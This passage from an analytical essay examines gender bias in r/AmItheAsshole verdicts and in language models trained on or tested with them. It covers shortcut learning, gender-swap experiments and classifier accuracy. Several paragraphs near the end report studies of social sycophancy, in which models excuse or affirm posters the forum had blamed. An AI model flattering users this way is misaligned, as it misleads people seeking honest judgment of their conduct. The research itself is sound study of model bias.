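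Even when a story is invented or generated, real voters judge it, so their verdict still shows what they think of the conduct described. But such stories weaken the claim that the forum's posts are "real-life anecdotes", as Lourie and colleagues call them, and can distort the mix of conflicts attributed to men and women. If the people who invent stories prefer selfish husbands as characters, selfish husbands would be more common in a model's training data from the forum than they are in real life.

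Comments written by models are a more serious problem, because a model's judgment would then be recorded as the forum's. Quick replies have an advantage on AITA, and a chatbot can produce a fluent verdict in seconds. If voters promote that verdict, the next corpus will include it as one the crowd approved. A model that favours women for reasons unrelated to Reddit could add that preference to the forum's record, and later models could learn it.

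The share of recent AITA text written by models is uncertain, and so is the strength of this loop. Researchers who want to know whether the forum caused a model's bias can avoid this problem by using only threads from before November 2022. To study the loop itself, they could compare the gap between men and women in those threads with the gap in newer ones, although a change in who posts or votes could also affect the gap.

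## What a model could learn from the verdicts

Betti and colleagues say that if voters are biased against men, models trained on their verdicts will probably be biased too. This suggests that the verdicts would be harmless if voters treated men and women alike and the gap arose only because men described worse behavior. Even then, a model that often can't tell good behavior from bad may learn to blame men more.

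### Fair voters and an unequal record

When a base model reaches the point in a thread where a commenter gives a verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible tag. Training then applies a penalty:

penalty = −ln P(the tag the commenter wrote | all the text before it)

The penalty is 0.1 if the model gave the right tag a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave that tag a probability of 0.1. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The formula does not distinguish between a detail that influenced the voters and one that merely tends to accompany something that did.

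Imagine a forum like the hypothetical one described earlier, whose even-handed voters blame 10% of the people who tell clear-cut stories and 60% of those who tell doubtful ones. Men and women post equally often, but women's stories are 80% clear-cut and men's are 50% clear-cut. The share of each group found at fault is therefore:

- Women: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%
- Men: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

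The odds ratio is about 2.15, close to the 2.21 on the real forum.

A model with no information about a post would give everyone a 27.5% chance of blame, for an average penalty of 0.588. Including the poster's gender would lower the penalty to 0.574, while including the kind of story would lower it to 0.447. Adding gender to the kind of story would not lower it any further. Training therefore favours learning about stories much more strongly than learning about gender. If a model always recognised the kind of story, "(26F)" would not improve its predictions, and changing the F to an M would not change its verdict.

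### When gender stands in for the story

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer without being the reason for it. Betti and colleagues had to stop their model from using "wife" as a shortcut for recognising men. Updates in which posters gave away the verdict are another shortcut, and the maker of an AITA dataset described by DVC, a machine-learning software project, tried to delete them. Gender becomes a useful shortcut for predicting verdicts whenever a model can't reliably identify the kind of story.

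Suppose a model can tell whether a story is doubtful 80% of the time. Few of the women's stories on this forum are doubtful, so when the model labels a woman's story doubtful, there is a 50% chance that it is, and the best estimate of her chance of blame is 35%. A man's story with the same label has an 80% chance of being doubtful, which puts his chance of blame at 50%. The 15-point difference is a sound inference from the data, even though no voter treated men and women differently.

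The table shows how much more blame a model would predict for a man than for a woman with the same story, averaged over all posts on the forum. The last column adds a small direct effect, in which voters blame men two percentage points more.

| How often the model sorts stories correctly | Fair voters | Voters 2 points harder on men |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 15 points | 17 points |
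| 80% | 10 points | 12 points |
| 95% | 3 points | 5 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 2 points |

At 80% accuracy, the model would give a man with a story clearly in his favor a 26% chance of blame on average, although voters would blame him only 10% of the time. It would give a woman with the same story a 17% chance.

Men on this forum are blamed more often, so this could be defended as good forecasting of the forum's verdicts. The forecast may not hold for people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel, because they are not a random sample of AITA's posters. If men post there mainly when they have done something questionable, its verdicts are a poor guide to men who ask a chatbot. Most users presumably also want a judgment of what they did rather than a prediction based on other men.

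The gap can change greatly when the model must pick one verdict instead of giving a probability. If the model knows only the gender, both estimates (35% and 20%) are below 50%, so it would clear everyone and appear unbiased. At 85% accuracy, a doubtful-looking story has a 53% chance of blame if a man tells it and 39% if a woman does. The model would then find half of all men at fault and no women, which is far more lopsided than the forum. At 95%, both estimates are above 50%, and changing the gender would never change the verdict. A gender-swap test that records only the final verdict could therefore miss a gap or greatly exaggerate it.

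The way developers prepare the text can also make a model bad at judging stories. In Dolma, for example, "YTA" often starts a comment with no story before it, but a model can still learn which words tend to follow each tag. If "your wife" follows YTA more often than NTA, the model could associate wives with blame for the poster. Most posters don't state their gender, so a word like this may often be the best clue to it, though it would mislead the model when a woman wrote about her wife. If a test changed the poster's gender and the other person's separately, a model using this shortcut would appear to judge anyone in conflict with a woman more harshly.

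### Adding a small direct effect

A direct effect of two percentage points is realistic, since commenters' preference for their own gender would put men at roughly that disadvantage. It would raise the share of men judged at fault from 35% to 37% and the odds ratio from 2.15 to 2.35, a change that would be hard to see in the forum's totals. It would also be hard for a model to learn. If a model already recognises the kind of story, accounting for the effect would lower its average penalty by only about 0.0004. The shortcut lowers the average penalty more than thirty times as much for a model that knows nothing about the story.

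A gender-swap test on one set of stories could not distinguish bias learned from voters from the model's own sorting errors. The test would show a gap of two points if the model sorted stories perfectly but learned from slightly biased voters, or if it learned from fair voters but sorted stories correctly 97% of the time.

Testing the same conflicts at different lengths would help distinguish a shortcut from a direct effect. A shortcut should matter most in a vague one-line prompt, such as "I (30M) argued with my sister, was I wrong?", and fade as the user adds the details that decide the case, while a direct effect should remain in the full story. Better models should also show a smaller gap if the cause is a shortcut, but not if they have learned a direct effect. Fernandes and colleagues tested 550 single sentences in 27 versions each, and the models' judgments varied with gender and pronoun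 alone. Running the same models on full-length versions would show whether that variation fades. Even if it did, the models could have learned the shortcut from text other than AITA.

Voters had agreed slightly less about the stories on which Sharma and colleagues saw models change their verdicts (84% to 87% agreement, against about 88% for the rest). Both a shortcut and a small direct effect would change verdicts in close cases like these, so this pattern does little to distinguish them.

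A model can also learn from the tone of a comment. Hou and colleagues had a language model rate the comments for empathy, and found that commenters were 2.4 percentage points more likely to express warmth or concern towards a poster of their own gender. If men and women shared this preference equally, a warm comment would be about 1.5 points more likely on a woman's post than on a man's, because women wrote most of the comments. A model could learn to be slightly kinder to women while giving the same verdicts, and a test that recorded only verdicts would miss this.

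### What classifiers trained on AITA pick up

The room for shortcuts depends on how well models can judge the stories. Classifiers trained on AITA have had limited success. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how readily chatbots side with their users, cites a version of BERT that predicted the forum's verdict from the post with only 62% accuracy. The study also tested general-purpose models on 4,000 posts, half of them by people judged to be at fault. They did only somewhat better, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 72%. Low scores don't prove that a model misunderstands the stories, because voters are unpredictable. On the imaginary forum, even a model that always recognised the kind of story would predict the verdict correctly for only 80% of posts.

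Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022), in *'Am I the Bad One'?*, reported much higher accuracy, but their classifiers probably relied on a shortcut. They collected about 175,000 posts and kept about 110,000 after cleaning. Voters had found the poster at fault in 24,105 of these. When trained on the full cleaned dataset, two of the four models never predicted "at fault". They were still right 78% of the time, because the poster was not at fault in 78% of the test posts. The other two models correctly identified only 2% and 3% of the at-fault posts.

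The researchers then built two smaller sets with 24,000 posts of each class. One was meant to contain medium-length posts and the other only posts longer than 512 words. Accuracy rose to about 80% on the medium-length set and 87% to 88% on the long one. Alhassan and colleagues suggest that long posts have more regular patterns.

A simpler explanation, based on the numbers, is that the model judged posts by their length. The cleaned data has only 24,105 at-fault posts, so both sets must contain nearly the same ones, whatever their length. The length limits can only have applied to posts that voters had cleared. In the "long" set, any post under 512 words would therefore be at fault, and about three quarters of all posts are that short. A model that could take in whole posts caught 75% of the at-fault posts in this set and wrongly flagged just 42 of the 6,027 others. A rule that labelled every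 short post at fault would do about as well.

Length is not usually such a good clue. When Xi and Singh predicted verdicts from sentence lengths alone, their F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false detections) was 0.38, worse than the 0.50 for random guessing. Their best model, based on BERT, reached 0.72. They didn't use gender or age as features, but BERT still processed the text of each post, where words like "husband" can reveal the poster's gender. Xi and Singh say it is unclear whether such models pick up "irrelevant statistics".

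A model can also take a shortcut by memorizing the verdicts on particular posts. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, trained models to predict from a post's title how each of about 13,000 AITA voters would judge it. Accuracy was 84% to 86% when the training data included other voters' verdicts on the same posts. On new posts it fell to between 67% and 70%, slightly below the 71% from always guessing "not at fault". The models had apparently learned which posts voters condemned more than the reasons for those verdicts.

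### Errors by gender

No one seems to have reported an AITA classifier's errors separately for male and female posters. Plepi and colleagues report accuracy by the voter's gender instead. Their most accurate method on new posts was right about 70% of the time for both male and female voters, but this doesn't show whether it would treat male and female posters equally.

Readers could easily mistake even the right figures for evidence of gender bias. On the imaginary forum, a model that always recognised the kind of story and chose the likelier verdict would be correct for 84% of women but only 75% of men. The model would have no gender bias, but verdicts on men would be harder to predict because more of their stories are doubtful and voters are split on those.

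*SocialGaze* (2024) shows that the reverse can also happen. It swapped the genders in about 300 AITA stories about conflicts with a partner of a different gender, then asked several language models for verdicts after a series of reasoning steps. The models predicted the forum's verdicts about equally well for men and women, but GPT-3.5 blamed 28% of the male narrators and 20% of the female ones for the same conduct. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but it is still a mistake to assume that equal accuracy means equal treatment.

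Models may also understand men's stories less well. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports higher error rates for text written by men in every type of classifier tested, including large language models. The study did not cover AITA, but posters there who used more sad words about themselves received much less blame. A model that missed a man's distress would miss a reason to clear him, and might rely more on what it had learned about men in general.

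*SocialGaze* also examined 742 stories with a stated age and found that the forum's split between YTA and NTA was nearly the same for narrators under 20, between 20 and 30, and over 30. A model would therefore gain little from using age as a shortcut to predict verdicts.

### Models trained on one-sided verdicts

An art project called Are You The Asshole (AYTA) shows how much verdict data can change a model. Morry Kolman, an internet artist, and Alex Petros, a developer, launched it in April 2022. According to their notes on the data, *Are You The Asshole Training Data*, they began with more than 100,000 pairs of posts and comments and kept those whose comment opened with a clear tag. They then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3, meaning they trained the existing model further on their own examples. One copy was trained on all the comments, one only on comments that blamed the poster, and one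 only on comments that cleared the poster. Vice's *Are You the Asshole?* reports that the project used over 60,000 posts.

Each copy's responses were as one-sided as its training data. In Tech Brew's *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?* (2022), Kolman recalls that the copy trained on blame generated a condemnation of someone who had taken soup to a sick friend. It also often generated accusations that people who had saved a life had done it for praise. The copy trained on favourable comments generated reasons to approve of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter.

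Every verdict in the blame-only data assigned blame, so the model could predict the verdict without using the story. The project confirms that a model can learn a verdict pattern strongly enough to override the facts of a case. It doesn't show what a milder skew would do, such as blame for 35% of men and 20% of women. The makers also chose which examples to share, rather than reporting the results of a systematic test.

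Researchers could turn the project into an experiment on gender by using the full set of comments to make training sets in which the gap between men and women is 0, 15 or 30 points. They could then train a copy of the same model on each set and give every copy the same gender-swapped stories. The results would show how much of a gap in the data passes into a model's verdicts. Including both short and full versions of the stories would show how much of that effect comes from the model using gender as a shortcut.

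### Training on both versions of a story

Developers can remove the shortcut with counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of every training story with the genders swapped and the verdict unchanged. On the imaginary forum, each doubtful story by a man would gain a copy by a woman, and each clear-cut story by a woman would gain a copy by a man. The voters' blame rate would then be 27.5% for both genders, so the poster's gender alone would not help a model predict the verdict.

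If voters blamed men two percentage points more often than women, augmentation would spread that penalty over both genders instead of removing it. The blame rate for clear-cut stories would be about 10.8% for everyone, between the original 10% for women and 12% for men. The penalty would be larger in stories that mostly men tell, because most of the original verdicts there would be on men. Part of the voters' bias would therefore remain as a difference between topics, with both men and women judged more harshly for typically male stories than for typically female ones.

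A model can still tell men's stories from women's by other signs. Even after training on swapped words, Betti and colleagues' model recognised a story about pregnancy as a woman's. This is often desirable, since the topic may matter to the verdict. But the model would also keep any link it had learned between blame and a typically male way of writing.

Stories about couples need more than one gender-swapped version. Exchanging all gendered words turns a husband who complains about his wife into a wife who complains about her husband. Training on both versions teaches the model to treat the two alike, but it could do so by being harder on men and equally harder on anyone in conflict with a man. These effects would cancel out in both versions but reappear in stories about two men or two women. To prevent this, developers would need all four combinations of genders, which the rewritten stories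 of Sharma and colleagues already provide.

Copying the verdicts also assumes that voters would have judged the swapped stories the same way. Nobody voted on those stories, and voters might have judged some of them differently in friendships and relationships, where Betti and colleagues found a gap against men. Augmentation would make the model fairer between men and women but possibly worse at predicting what AITA would say. That is reasonable for a chatbot that advises people, but not for a model meant to simulate the forum. The model would still learn the forum's other standards, such as its leniency towards people who fail to do what a relative expects of them.

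## Whether models change their verdict when the genders in a forum story are swapped

Sharma and colleagues used their four versions of each story to measure how much each person's gender affects a model's verdict. The four models they tested were slightly less likely to blame the poster if she was a woman. They were considerably more likely to blame a poster of either gender if the other person in the conflict was a woman.

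### Making the four versions

The researchers kept AITA posts with a single counter-party, a stated gender for both people and at least 70% agreement on YTA or NTA, which left 11,270. They had GPT-4o change the gender of one or both people in each post, with as few other changes as possible. In one story, a 28-year-old man who is tired of finding his boyfriend's dried-up contact lenses on the floor and in the car has started dropping them on him. The rewrites change "(28m)" to "(28f)", "boyfriend" to "girlfriend", or both. They also correct a lower-case "i" and a missing "an", so the versions differ slightly in more than gender.

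Some stories needed bigger changes. The instructions to GPT-4o give the example of a male poster whose sister tells his exhausted, pregnant wife to stop complaining. If the poster becomes a woman, her husband cannot be pregnant, so she is pregnant instead and the insult is aimed at her. Readers could reasonably judge that poster differently for reasons other than gender. GPT-4o also had to reject swaps that ruined the conflict, so the stories that depend most on gender probably dropped out, much as they did when Betti and colleagues matched men's stories with women's.

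Crowd workers rated 100 sample rewrites 4.2 out of 5 on average for naturalness. In a separate check of 50 rewrites, the counter-party had the intended gender in every rewrite, but the poster did in only 92%. Failed rewrites make the poster's gender seem to matter less than it does, but so few failures would hide only a small part of the effect.

### Whose gender matters

The test covered GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B and a "distilled" DeepSeek model (a Qwen model retrained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning). Each model had to answer YTA if the poster or everyone was at fault and NTA otherwise, then give a one-sentence reason. The table shows how often each model blamed the poster, with the poster's gender first in each heading.

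| Model | Man v. man | Man v. woman | Woman v. man | Woman v. woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (distilled) | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

GPT-5 mini blamed 23% of male posters in conflict with a woman and 13% of female posters in conflict with a man. Most of this 10-point gap comes from the gender of the other person in the conflict. When that stays the same, changing the poster from a woman to a man raises the blame rate by one or two points.

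A test that swaps both genders at once would miss this. The 2024 study *SocialGaze* swapped both in AITA stories about couples, so the 8-point gap it found in GPT-3.5's verdicts may also have come mostly from the partner's gender. Sharma and colleagues cite two other 2024 studies in which gender swaps changed models' judgments, one by Bajaj and colleagues on moral judgments and one by Levy and colleagues on relationship conflicts. Sharma and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have varied the two genders separately in full AITA stories.

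### Flips and chance

Each story allows four comparisons in which only one person's gender changes. Two change the poster's gender, once with a male counter-party and once with a female one, and two change the counter-party's gender, once with a male poster and once with a female one. That makes about 45,000 comparisons per model. A comparison is a "flip" if the two verdicts differ. A flip favours women if the model blames a man but clears a woman for the same conduct, or if it blames a poster for conduct towards a woman that it excuses towards a man.

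The verdict flipped in 5.2% to 19.1% of comparisons, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of the flips favoured women. The net change is the number of flips that favoured women minus the number that went against them, divided by the number of comparisons. For GPT-5 mini, it is (3,502 − 1,326) / 45,065, or 4.8 percentage points. Across the four models, it ranges from 1.7 to 5.2 points.

These figures average the comparisons that change the poster's gender with those that change the counter-party's. The next table separates them and adds odds ratios from a regression. An odds ratio below 1 means the model was less likely to blame the poster when that person was a woman.

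| Model | Flips | Net change, poster | Net change, counter-party | Odds ratio, female poster | Odds ratio, female counter-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (distilled) | 6.3% | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 1.0 points | 3.8 points | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 1.6 points | 8.1 points | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 1.1 points | 9.4 points | 0.91 | 2.7 |

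The flip rate is a poor measure of gender bias because models do not always give the same verdict on the same text. Sharma and colleagues ran each version of 150 stories five times. For GPT-5 mini, 90% to 93% of runs matched the majority verdict, which implies that two runs on identical text would disagree at least 10% of the time, about as often as its verdicts flipped when a gender changed. Chance could also produce the DeepSeek model's flip rate. Llama's verdicts are much steadier, so its flips are harder to attribute to chance.

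Chance flips should go in both directions equally often, so they cancel out in the net change. The net change is therefore the better measure of gender's effect, but it would also hide real effects that went in opposite directions in different stories.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provide a useful comparison, though they did not vary gender. They gave four other models 2,939 AITA posts with small edits that should not matter, such as a different time of day. The edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and the models disagreed with themselves on unchanged text 4% to 13% of the time. These models chose among five verdicts, which allows more flips than a choice of two. Retelling a story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. By that standard, gender has a modest influence on any single verdict. What makes it a bias is that it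 pushes so many of them in the same direction.

### Why the odds ratio is so much larger than the net change

A ninefold increase in the odds of blame and a net change of a few points may seem to contradict each other, but both describe the same verdicts. The regression estimates the odds of blame for each story from the two genders:

log-odds of blame = β₀ + β₁ × (female poster) + β₂ × (female counter-party) + β₃ × (both female) + uᵢ

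Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 if false. The last term, uᵢ, is story i's tendency to attract blame, which is the same in all four versions. The odds ratio for a female counter-party is *e* raised to the power β₂. For GPT-5 mini, β₂ is 2.22, so the odds ratio is 9.2.

The effect of multiplying the odds by 9.2 depends on where a story starts.

| Chance of blame with a male counter-party | Chance with a female counter-party |
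|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% |

If every story had started with a 20% chance of blame, GPT-5 mini would have blamed posters 50 percentage points more often. The actual increase was only 8 points because the model strongly favored one verdict or the other on most stories. According to the regression, a typical story about two men had odds of blame of about 1 to 17,000, and multiplying those odds by nine still leaves almost no chance of blame. Comparing only the overall blame rates for male posters, 14% and 23%, ignores the differences between stories and gives an odds ratio of about 1.8.

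Qwen has the smallest odds ratio for the counter-party but the largest net change, because the regression places more of Qwen's stories in the middle of the range, where a small effect can change the verdict.

But the largest odds ratios are probably too high. If the regression's assumptions held, dividing the flips towards blame by the flips away from it should give nearly the same answer. For GPT-5 mini, changing the counter-party from a man to a woman produced 2,263 flips towards blame and 447 away from it, a ratio of about 5. The same calculation gives 4.4 for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 2.4 for the DeepSeek model. Only Qwen's ratio matches the regression. The others may differ because the regression assumes that each story's underlying tendency to draw blame follows a bell curve, which may not suit models that clear almost everyone.

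A range of about 2.4 to 5 therefore seems safer than the published 2.7 to 9.2. The flips imply that the poster being a woman lowers the odds of blame by about 11% to 38%, compared with 9% to 52% in the regression. The direction is the same in every model with both methods.

### Couples, families and friends

In one story, the poster, a man, refuses to move near his boyfriend's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the higher rent and the debt. The boyfriend enrols and then drops out. All four models judged the poster not to be at fault. When the story had a girlfriend instead, three of the four blamed him, and only the DeepSeek model gave the same verdict as before. Llama's first response called his decision reasonable, but its second criticised him for putting his own financial concerns above "your girlfriend's educational goals and aspirations".

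In its new verdict, GPT-5 mini blamed both people and called the girlfriend's behaviour childish. The instructions used one label, YTA, for both "everyone's at fault" and "the narrator alone is at fault", so the test counts this as a flip in the woman's favour. Some of these flips may mean that a model became harsher on both people. Separate labels for the two verdicts would show how many.

The swap also changed whether the couple was same-sex, but the models' reaction to that explains little of the overall effect. If the whole effect came from models blaming posters in same-sex couples less, changing a boyfriend to a girlfriend would raise the blame for male posters but lower it for female ones. Instead, GPT-5 mini's blame rate across all stories rose by nine points for men and eight for women. The regression's β₃, which would also pick up such a difference, was close to zero in every model.

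Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on the 6,855 stories that were clearly not about romantic partners. A female counter-party still raised the odds of blame in all four models, by a factor of 2.1 (Qwen) to 4.2 (Llama). Llama's factor was about half of what it was in the full data. A female poster still had lower odds of blame in three models, but Qwen's result was no longer significant (p = 0.057).

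The effect thus did not require a romantic partner, but it was stronger with one. The counter-party was a romantic partner in 51% to 60% of the stories where making the counter-party female led the model to blame the poster, compared with 30% to 35% of the stories where the verdict never changed.

The effect also varied with the subject of the quarrel. The researchers labelled each story with one or more of 47 themes and estimated how each theme changed the effect, controlling for the other themes. In GPT-5 mini, the effect of a female counter-party was 7.3 points larger in stories about marriage and 5.1 points larger in those about housework, but 4.6 points smaller in stories about family and 4.7 points smaller in those about friends. The other models showed the same pattern for family and, less consistently, for friends and marriage.

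This only partly resembles the pattern that Betti and colleagues found among the forum's voters. The exception there was friendship and relationships, which the researchers treated as one topic. In the models, the results for stories about friends are more like those for stories about family. If the same were true of voters, the exception would mainly concern romantic partners.

The effect of the poster's gender hardly varied by theme. The only significant difference was a slightly larger effect for the education theme in GPT-5 mini, which may be due to chance because the researchers tested many combinations of theme and model.

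### How the models rated the other person

Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the counter-party from 1 to 10 on seven qualities in 15% of the stories, to see what changes when the counter-party becomes a woman. The ratings moved in the same direction in all four models.

| Quality of the counter-party | Change when she is a woman |
|---|---|
| Sympathy she evokes | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| Harm or distress she experienced | +0.29 to +0.47 |
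| Reasonableness of her actions | +0.29 to +0.49 |
| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 |
| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 |
| Control over the situation | −0.22 to −0.15 |

Moral typecasting would predict much of this, since the models treated the same person as less of an agent and more of a victim when she was a woman. But vulnerability and the need for protection did not predict changes in the verdict as consistently as sympathy, harm and reasonableness did. Where the link was significant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the sympathy rating went with 38% to 58% higher odds that the model would start to blame the poster, compared with 34% to 62% for reasonableness. The models seem to have treated a woman as easier to hurt and also to have treated her side of the quarrel as better justified, which the "women are wonderful" effect would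 predict.

These links do not show that the ratings caused the verdicts. The models gave the ratings in answer to a separate prompt, and something else about a story could affect both its ratings and its verdict. The DeepSeek model showed few significant links, although its ratings shifted about as much as the other models' ratings did.

The researchers also had three of the models judge 766 of the posts as a person from each of 19 countries. Making the other person in the story female raised the odds of blame for every country, and the effect was no smaller for countries with greater gender equality. Telling a model to answer as a Norwegian or a Pakistani may change little except the style of its answers, so these results are better evidence that the pattern persists across prompts than of how people in those countries judge.

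### How leniency hides flips

A model that blames almost no one has little room to show bias in its verdicts. Voters had blamed about 20% of the posters in the stories Sharma and colleagues used, while the DeepSeek model blamed 4%, Llama 8%, GPT-5 mini 18% and Qwen 25%. Making the other party female roughly doubled the DeepSeek model's blame rate for male posters, from 3% to 6%, and raised Qwen's by half, from 20% to 30%. The DeepSeek model's relative increase was larger, but it had a third as many flipped verdicts as Qwen and a much smaller net change.

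Even when the DeepSeek model cleared a male poster regardless of the counter-party's gender, it rated a female counter-party 0.41 points higher for sympathy than a male one. A user would not see this difference in the verdict, but might notice it in the tone of the advice.

Several studies have found that models excuse posters whom the forum blamed. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 highly rated AITA posts, with similar numbers of blamed and cleared posters. The models' majority verdict cleared 36.0% of the people the forum had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those it had cleared. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with 51% of the forum's verdicts against posters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 74%. Translating the posts into Chinese made DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 much more lenient. A gender-swap test of these two models could therefore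 produce fewer changed verdicts in Chinese than in English, even if their attitudes to men and women were the same in both languages.

Other researchers call this leniency social sycophancy, meaning that chatbots affirm their users too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. Because the forum had blamed every poster, any disagreement about fault looks lenient, so that figure alone cannot distinguish leniency from ordinary disagreement. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence because they include errors in both directions.

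Leniency also varies between models. In *Social Sycophancy*, an early version of the *ELEPHANT* study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) made eight models choose between YTA and NTA. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the posters the forum had blamed and blamed only 5% of those it had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash was harsher, clearing 18% of the blamed posters and blaming 47% of the cleared ones. A bias toward blaming one group more would therefore be harder to detect in most of these models than in Gemini.

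The same study also found a gender pattern in unswapped posts. When the forum had blamed the poster, models were more likely to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to excuse the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. This fits the idea that models are harsher on people in conflict with women. But models were also more likely to excuse posters who mentioned a mother, the opposite of what a simple preference for women would produce. The posts may describe different behavior toward mothers than toward girlfriends, and only a swap can rule out that explanation.

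The wording of the request may matter even more than the choice of model. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict, the models put the poster alone at fault in 38.2% of cases, in a sample chosen to include many such verdicts. When they gave the models the story with no instructions, the figure fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies contained no identifiable verdict. Most people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel do not ask for a one-word verdict. For them, any bias may appear mainly in how the reply describes each person. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) tests for this kind of bias in invented scenarios.

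### Stories the models may have seen

A model that has memorised the forum's verdict on a story may be less likely to change its own verdict when the genders are swapped than it would be with an unfamiliar story. An experiment with simpler material suggests that this is a real risk. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 one-sentence scenarios from published studies of moral judgment and changed a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning. For example, they changed a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" so that it was done "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

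Across all 30 scenarios, the average rating shifted by 2.20 points among 374 people, but by only 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is also in the gender-swap test. Schröder and colleagues argue that models respond more to how closely a text resembles their training data than to what it means. Their results fit that explanation but do not prove that the models had seen these particular scenarios. A model might also have mistaken an odd sentence, such as the one about shaving, for a typo, even though the instructions warned that the strange wording was deliberate.

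If models stick to familiar verdicts in the same way on AITA, Sharma and colleagues underestimated the gender effects. A model could also recognise the original version of a story but not the rewrites, which would distort the comparison less predictably. Researchers could check whether models agree with the forum more often on the original combination of genders than on the other three. They could also swap the genders in posts written after a model's training data ends. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data, and those posts could be used to test models trained before then.

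### No human verdicts and no ages

Nobody has asked people to judge the swapped stories, so the test shows that these models judge the same conduct differently depending on gender, but not whether they do so more than people would. The closest human comparison is the six-point gap Betti and colleagues found in their matched pairs, in which the other person's gender often differed too. The equivalent gap in the models, between a man in conflict with a woman and a woman in conflict with a man, is 4 to 10 points. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the stories differ and poor matches may explain much of the human gap.

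The test uses only two genders, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't cover non-binary people. It also includes only four models, all fairly small or old. A larger assistant might follow the details of a story more closely and rely less on gender, or it might be so lenient that its verdicts hardly ever changed.

The rewrites leave every stated age unchanged, and no one seems to have published a similar test that changes the ages in AITA stories. Changing "(28m)" to "(58m)" can turn a family quarrel into a different one. Quarrels with neighbours or colleagues would be a good place to start because they would need fewer other changes.

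## Whether the models' bias comes from the forum

The gender-swap tests show that models judge some forum stories differently when the genders change, but they do not show where the models learned to do so. The bias could come from AITA's verdicts or from other writing about men and women, including novels, newspapers and other forums. It could also come from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

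These explanations lead to different predictions. If pretraining text in general is responsible, a base model should already show the bias. If AITA in particular is responsible, a model trained without the forum's text should show less bias. If post-training is responsible, the base model should show little bias, and the post-trained model's bias should be strongest on subjects that developers and raters treat with special care, such as violence against women. The causes can also overlap. Raters' judgments reflect the wider culture, and researchers have trained preference models on Reddit votes, so forum users' opinions can also enter during post-training.

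### The same misconduct by a man and by a woman

*Harsher on Male?* tested ten models on GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 invented conflicts in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly. Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders for the two people. Other models and then human experts discarded any that hinted at gender or seemed unrealistic. Software then filled in the genders. In one scenario, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and diverts the money for the bees' winter sugar. The narrator is a man with a girlfriend in one version and a woman with a boyfriend in the other. The question in both versions is whether the narrator's reaction was reasonable.

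The models answered in their own words, and Gemini 3 Pro scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how fully it blamed the narrator. In conflicts between partners, the average score was 83 for male narrators and 60 for female narrators. All ten models blamed men more, by between 7.5 points (Kimi 2.5) and 37.4 points (Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro). Replies to men also contained more condemnation and less empathy.

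The gap was only 6 points (69 against 63) in public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. The other person has no stated gender in those scenarios, so only the narrator's gender changes, whereas both genders change in the scenarios about couples. The larger gap for couples fits the finding of Sharma and colleagues that the other person's gender matters more than the poster's. But the two sets of scenarios also describe different kinds of conduct, so the difference between the gaps does not isolate the effect of the other person's gender.

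Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies and was also one of the ten models tested. If it is biased, it might read the same reply as harsher when it addresses a man. Rescoring with GPT-5.4 gave a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 is also harsher on men, so it may share the bias. A check with human readers is more reassuring. Three volunteers compared 200 pairs of replies without seeing the prompts or being told the narrator's gender. Their majority view of which reply blamed the narrator more matched Gemini's 78% of the time.

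The gap tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious. This could be because the models relied on gender mainly in doubtful cases, or because serious misconduct pushed both scores close to the maximum.

None of these stories comes from AITA, so the bias is not limited to threads that a model might have memorised. But each story is a first-person account of a quarrel and ends by asking for a judgment, much like an AITA post, so a bias learned from the forum could easily carry over.

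### Single sentences about what people deserve

Fernandes and colleagues used sentences that look much less like forum posts. Each sentence makes a claim about fairness, such as that someone deserves a raise for working hard, and has 27 versions that differ in pronouns, names and gender markers. Nine models labelled each of the 14,850 versions "fair" or "unfair".

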